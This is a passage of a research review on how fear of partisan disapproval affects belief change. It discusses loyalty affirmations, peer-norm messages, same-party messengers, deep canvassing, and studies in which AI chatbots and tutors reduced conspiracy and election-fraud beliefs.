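Reactors were assigned at random, so their loyalty ratings show roughly how loyal the predictors would have felt if they had listed nothing. Reactors averaged 5.45. Predictors who listed loyal acts averaged 0.25 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08), while those who listed disloyal acts averaged 0.54 points lower. About two thirds of the gap between the two groups of predictors therefore came from the disloyalty task.

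If expected rejection moved in the same proportions, listing loyal acts would account for about 0.17 of the 0.54 points. Predictors who had listed nothing would have expected rejection of about 3.50, and the loyalty exercise would have reduced predictors' error from about 1.14 points to 0.97, or roughly 15%. The reduction appears to be 36% when measured against the disloyalty group.

This calculation is rough because the exercise could change people's expectations more than how loyal they feel. Someone who has always felt loyal might never have considered that their record would count in their favour. A comparison group of predictors who wrote about their meals would have resolved this uncertainty.

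In the 2025 draft, Spelman and colleagues write that the exercise produced more accurate expectations. In the published abstract, Spelman (2026) says only that it "was associated with" them, and that the inflated expectations "may reflect" a concern about seeming disloyal. Random assignment justifies the claim that the choice of task changed people's expectations, but the further claim that the loyalty exercise is better than no exercise needs the more cautious wording.

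A Kellogg Insight article omits that caution and recommends the exercise as a practical tool. It says that people who recalled their loyalty expected less rejection, but doesn't mention that they were compared with people who had just recalled their disloyalty. The exercise takes little effort and is probably harmless, but nobody yet knows how much good it does.

### Who was doing the judging

The reactors had all changed their own minds about some issue. The researchers told everyone this to make the comparison fair, since predictors who imagined a strict party loyalist would have been predicting the wrong person's reaction. They also made sure that nobody judged a person who had changed their mind on the same topic.

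This makes the measured error more trustworthy but less useful outside the study. People who have broken with their party on climate change have a reason to forgive someone who has done so on guns. Members who have never broken with the party might be harsher, and they are the ones a dissenter is likely to worry about. A typical dissenter may therefore face more than the 2.36 points of rejection.

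The exercise also gave predictors no information about other members. They became more accurate because their expectations fell and the true figure happened to be lower still. In a group that did punish dissent severely, recalling loyal acts might lower expectations just as much and make people less accurate. A dissenter could then speak up with false confidence and be punished.

The reactors also never saw the list of loyal acts, and they might have been kinder if they had. *Redefining Loyalty*, a study of mainstream and dissident Republicans, found that both groups felt warmer towards members they saw as more loyal to the party. Mainstream Republicans also felt warmer towards dissidents whom they expected to support the party in future, but expecting further dissent from them made no clear difference. These are correlations, and people may see those they like as more loyal. Still, they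 suggest that dissenters could reduce the actual social cost of dissent, as well as the cost they expect, by telling others what they have done for the party.

### From less fear to better reasoning

Study 5 measured what people expected. It did not measure their willingness to tell other members about their change of mind, and it gave them no evidence to read. All of them had already moved away from the party's view, so the exercise came too late to affect how they had weighed the arguments that persuaded them.

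A loyalty affirmation may not improve how people read evidence. Ordinary self-affirmation has people think about something other than politics, such as friends or music, so that the disputed issue seems less important to their worth. A loyalty affirmation instead has them spend several minutes thinking about their party and everything they have done for it. In the energy-law experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to the party's position. Listing loyal acts might likewise make people less afraid of their party but also more inclined to agree with it.

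The table task could separate these effects if partisans first listed loyal acts, listed disloyal acts or wrote about their meals. If fear of rejection distorts their reading, those who listed loyal acts should make fewer mistakes with unwelcome tables than those who wrote about meals. If thinking about the party matters more, the loyal-acts group would make just as many mistakes, or more, even though they expected less rejection.

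## Experiments with peer norms, trusted messengers and non-judgmental conversation

Partisans who fear the social cost of accepting evidence could learn what others on their side actually think, instead of recalling their own loyalty. They could also hear the evidence from someone on their side, or discuss it with someone who won't hold their answer against them. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but have seldom checked whether they work by lowering the social cost.

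### Telling people what their peers think

Heltzel found pluralistic ignorance about listening to opponents, but people can also misjudge what their allies believe about the facts. Suppose 12 of the 20 Democrats in a local club doubt that gun bans reduce crime, but each keeps quiet because they think only two or three others agree. Publishing the real figure would show the doubters that they are in the majority.

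The figure would also be evidence about gun bans, because 12 sensible people may have good reasons for their doubts. If the doubters then read a study of the bans more fairly, the cause could be either the reassurance or what the figure implied about the bans. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what other people do or believe, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve of. A message that 16 of the 20 members would think no less of a doubter describes an injunctive norm. It contains almost no information about guns, so if it changed how members read the study, the natural explanation would be that they expected less disapproval for doubting.

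Ecker, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Combining refutations and social norms increases belief change*, tested descriptive norms in three experiments. Participants saw claims that suited their worldview, along with a refutation, information about what their peers believed, or both. In the first experiment, a single figure for peers' belief had some effect, but less than a refutation. In the second, four values presented in words made little difference. In the third, a graph of 25 values worked about as well as a refutation, and the two together worked best. A graph may make it easier to see where most people stand, but this one also showed many more values, so the format may not be the only reason it worked.

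These experiments measured belief, and people may have changed their beliefs without fearing disapproval. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms*, told participants that an action was popular among people they identified with. They also told some participants that it was unpopular among people they did not identify with, such as supporters of another party. The added message made participants less keen on the action. If people mainly want to fit in with their own side, it should have made the action more attractive, or at least no less so. Few people worry about losing standing among opponents, so the participants were probably treating other people's choices as information.

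Spelman and colleagues collected figures that could be used in a message about approval, but the exercise they tested instead asked people about their own loyalty.

Such a message may not be enough. In *They approve but they don't act*, a paper on environmentally sustainable behaviour, messages about what others do and approve of strongly affected people's ideas of the norm, but overall did not make them more persuaded.

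In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Similarly, participants whose chatbot played a member of their own party came to see that party as further from their own position if the chatbot disagreed with them than if it agreed. Nearly three quarters of this effect remained at least four weeks later, although all the other effects had faded. The conversations did not detectably change participants' own positions.

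Norms may have more influence on what people share in public. In *The Misleading count* (2024), researchers displayed the number of users who considered a post misleading next to its likes. Across three experiments with 1,709 Americans and 804 people in Britain, this reduced participants' stated likelihood of sharing inaccurate posts on partisan issues by 25%. The count had more effect when it came from fellow partisans than from users in general. This may be because people care what their own side thinks of their posts, or because they trust their own side's judgment more. The experiments measured intentions to share, and people may decline to share a post they still believe.

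Any honest use of norms also depends on the real figures. If 18 of the 20 Democrats firmly believe in gun bans, the two doubters would learn from the published number that they are even more isolated than they feared.

### Hearing it from one's own side

In 2007, American states were arguing over whether to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why*, used the dispute to test how much it matters who makes an argument. They had already measured the cultural values of the 1,538 American adults who took part.

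One group gave their views on the vaccine without reading any arguments. Another read an argument for universal vaccination and one against it, with no names attached. The remaining 1,032 people read the same two arguments under photographs of invented policy experts, each with a list of his books. One expert's list included *The War on American Manhood*, and another's included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. In earlier tests, other people had guessed each man's values from his picture and books, so the researchers knew what values readers would attribute to him. They assigned experts to arguments at random.

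The table shows how risky two opposed groups considered the vaccine, on a scale from 1 to 4 where higher numbers mean more risk and less benefit:

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without names | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each group's expert argues its expected side | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
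| The experts swap sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced arguments pushed the groups apart, and familiar spokesmen seemed to push them further. When the experts swapped sides, the gap almost vanished.

These figures are estimates from a statistical model for a typical member of each group, and they are imprecise. For example, swapping the experts reduced the gap by 0.67 points, with a margin of error of about 0.47. The researchers tested the first two conditions in April and the others in August, so comparisons between the two sets are less reliable than comparisons within them.

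The swap also may not have improved anyone's reasoning. Public health officials had recommended the vaccine, and only half of the reduction came from hierarchical individualists worrying less. The other half came from egalitarian communitarians worrying more after an expert who seemed to share their values argued against it. A trusted messenger can lead people away from the best evidence as easily as towards it, which also happens when people adopt their party's mistaken position.

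Kahan and colleagues advise against arranging such swaps in real debates, since people who suspect manipulation may trust the message less. They cite Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered mandatory vaccination in 2007. His support might have reassured other conservatives, but it soon emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the state legislature overturned the order. The researchers prefer a debate in which people with varied values argue on both sides. The last row of the table suggests this would help, though much less than the swap.

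Party leaders had a similar influence in an experiment reported in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026). Participants read misinformation about a new vaccine, and some then read a correction attributed to Democratic or Republican leaders. Only a correction attributed to leaders of the reader's own party made the vaccine seem less harmful, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans. Like the HPV study, this experiment measured beliefs about risk and did not test how accurately people read evidence with a known right answer.

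### Lower cost or higher trust

A conservative who sees another conservative endorse a vaccine may conclude that they can endorse it too without losing friends. Or they may think the speaker is more honest and better informed than a liberal who says the same thing. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show why shared values make a source more credible. The participants judged strangers in an online survey, so their answers could not have affected their friendships.

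Corrections about climate change help separate the two explanations. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, varied the party of the politician who corrected a false claim. According to The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018), Democrats agreed with climate science more after a correction from a Republican than after the same correction from a Democrat. Independents also responded best to Republicans. A Republican's approval doesn't make Democrats safer within their own party, so something else must explain their response.

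UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports the researchers' suggestion that people find Republican endorsements of climate science convincing because making them may harm the speaker. This would be a sensible way to weigh evidence. Suppose a Democratic politician would endorse climate science 90% of the time if it were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong, which gives the endorsement a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a Republican would endorse it 20% of the time if it were right and only 4% if it were wrong, the ratio is 5. A voter who starts out 50% confident should be 60% confident after hearing the Democrat, or 83% confident after hearing the Republican instead.

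Reassurance could still have an added effect on Republicans, but the results for Democrats and independents show that a messenger can change beliefs through credibility alone. By contrast, neither party had an established position on the new vaccine. A statement from the other party would then be less surprising, and readers may have relied on their usual trust in their own leaders.

Messengers do not always make much difference. Nieman Lab describes research in which corrections moved beliefs by only 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, and slightly more when they came from the reader's own side. In a British experiment with 1,841 people, researchers attributed a fact check about immigration and the health service to an independent organisation, a left-wing newspaper or a right-wing one. The source had little effect overall, and the corrected beliefs did not last until the follow-up survey.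 *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a research review from Democratic Erosion, finds that messengers from the reader's own party are promising but that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Conversations without judgment

Someone from outside a person's group can also change how a conversation feels. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, studied canvassers who talked to voters at their doors about unauthorised immigrants. The canvassers expressed interest in voters' views and did not criticise hostile remarks. They hoped that voters would feel less need to defend themselves and might even persuade themselves of a different view. Kalla and Broockman expected the conversations to protect people's self-image, which is close to the reasoning behind self-affirmation.

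In the first experiment, canvassers reached 2,374 voters in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections and had one of three randomly assigned conversations with each. In the full version, canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They then corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the exchange of stories. The third conversation lasted about a minute and was unrelated to immigration.

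The shorter version had no detectable effect. The full version increased support for welcoming policies (d = 0.09 on average across the follow-up surveys) and slightly reduced prejudice (d = 0.07). On average, people strongly supported 33% of these policies after the full conversation and 29% after the unrelated one. The changes were small, but the policy effect was still there three to six months later, and President Trump was campaigning hard against immigration during that time. The estimates include people who opened the door but declined to talk, so the effect on those who had the conversation was larger.

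The experiment shows that exchanging stories mattered, but it can't show that a lack of judgment was the reason. Voters in the full version talked for 11 minutes on average, compared with five in the shorter one, and the extra time may itself have helped. Kalla and Broockman say they cannot isolate the mechanism. Their later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), separated several kinds of storytelling and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. If perspective-getting explains the effect, people may be responding more to what they learn from the stories than to a feeling of safety.

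The canvassers also could not change how voters' friends would react. A Republican who softened their views on immigration during the conversation still had to decide whether to tell other Republicans. Kalla and Broockman measured attitudes and support for policies, which depend on values as well as facts, and did not test how voters evaluated evidence.

Friendly conversations between opponents often change feelings without changing opinions. A British experiment with 582 Labour and Conservative voters tested ten-minute online chats about a contentious issue. The chats made people more sympathetic towards the other party's supporters and more willing to talk to them again, but had no clear effect on opinions. In an American experiment, Democrats and Republicans discussed the 2020 election result soon after the inauguration. They disliked the other party less afterwards, and the change lasted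 at least three days.

Facts often seem unpersuasive in personal conversations. Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), about research on ordinary citizens' attempts to persuade one another, reports that bombarding people with facts to prove them wrong was not effective. Yet facts have worked well in people's conversations with a computer program.

### Dialogues with AI

A chatbot can argue with someone for as long as they like and respond to their particular reasons, and it can't drop them as a friend or expel them from a group. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model that replied with evidence tailored to them. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among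 people who considered the belief very important to their identity.

Costello and colleagues' explanation is that earlier corrections were too shallow and general. They point out that committed believers often know a great deal about their theory and can outargue a sceptic who knows less. A different explanation is that people found it easier to give way because nobody they knew was watching.

Several later experiments favour the view that the dialogues work through their arguments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran the dialogues with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. If people changed their minds because a machine can't think badly of them, those who thought they were talking to a human should have changed their minds less. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference.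 However, a human expert whom participants will never meet again can't exclude them from a group either, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility that being away from friends helps.

After someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought the attack was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a study of 789 Americans conducted within days of the attack. Those who discussed their theory with a language model ended up believing it less than those who discussed an unrelated topic with a model or read a fact sheet (d = 0.38). Privacy alone can't explain the difference, because the comparison group was just as free from onlookers.

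*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the procedure on 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted in most of them. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies, citing later work by Costello and colleagues.

The arguments might still work only in private, since someone could accept a good argument when alone but reject it in front of members of their party. None of these experiments added an audience from the participant's own group, so they can't show how much less persuasive the arguments would be in front of one.

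Chatbots also persuade people less when they seem biased towards the opposing political party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists would consider mistaken, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the opposing party. A stronger warning added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

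Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% who received the stronger warning. A general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference, so people seem to have minded bias against their own party in particular. That may be why the conspiracy dialogues could work even for people who strongly distrusted AI, as Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports.

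Everyone in this experiment had the same privacy, and the chatbot had the same instructions whichever warning people saw. The warnings changed how people saw the source, which removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's persuasive effect. They reduced persuasion whether or not participants' mistaken beliefs matched their party's position, which is hard to explain if people were mainly protecting their party's answers.

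DiGiuseppe and Robison also analysed the transcripts and found that people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but did not become clearly more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning better than a simple loss of interest. But a careful person might respond the same way to a source that may be slanted, since a biased adviser's claims deserve more checking. The researchers measured belief only straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the persuasion or the resistance lasted.

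### Evidence without reassurance

If fear of sanction were the main obstacle, evidence alone should do little to change a belief that has come to signal party loyalty. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, tested this on one of the hardest topics. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, they gave 871 conservative Republicans an online course. Some took about 24 modules on election security and claims of fraud, including false claims by Democrats, while the others studied the branches of government. Both groups had an AI tutor to explain the material and a reward for learning it, but no reward for changing their beliefs.

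People who took the election course ended up about 10 points more confident in American elections, on a 100-point scale, than those who didn't. Among Republicans who started out distrustful, the difference was about 15 points. Stagnaro and colleagues found that the effects persisted two weeks later. By then Trump had won, which may have raised Republicans' trust in elections, but it would have done so in both groups.

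The course covered how elections work and did not discuss how other Republicans would react to a change of mind. Its effect was larger among people who knew more about politics, which counts against the idea that better-informed partisans are better at resisting unwelcome facts. Earlier attempts to correct beliefs about election fraud had mostly failed, but they were much briefer. Some of the stubbornness that researchers attribute to identity may therefore have been a response to limited evidence.

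The psychologist Kerem Oktar objects in Nautilus that he would not expect information alone to have a large and lasting effect on beliefs that tie people to their families, churches and political groups. The election course is a strong reply, but the participants took it online and could keep their new opinion to themselves. They did not have to defend it at a party meeting, where giving up the old belief might have had social consequences.

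Some evidence suggests that private persuasion affects what people are willing to say to others. According to MIT Sloan, people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with the chatbot became more willing to challenge others who believed in such theories, and more likely to say they would unfollow them online. The chatbot had given them arguments but no reassurance about how anyone would respond. These were only stated intentions, and contradicting a stranger online is much easier than contradicting a friend.
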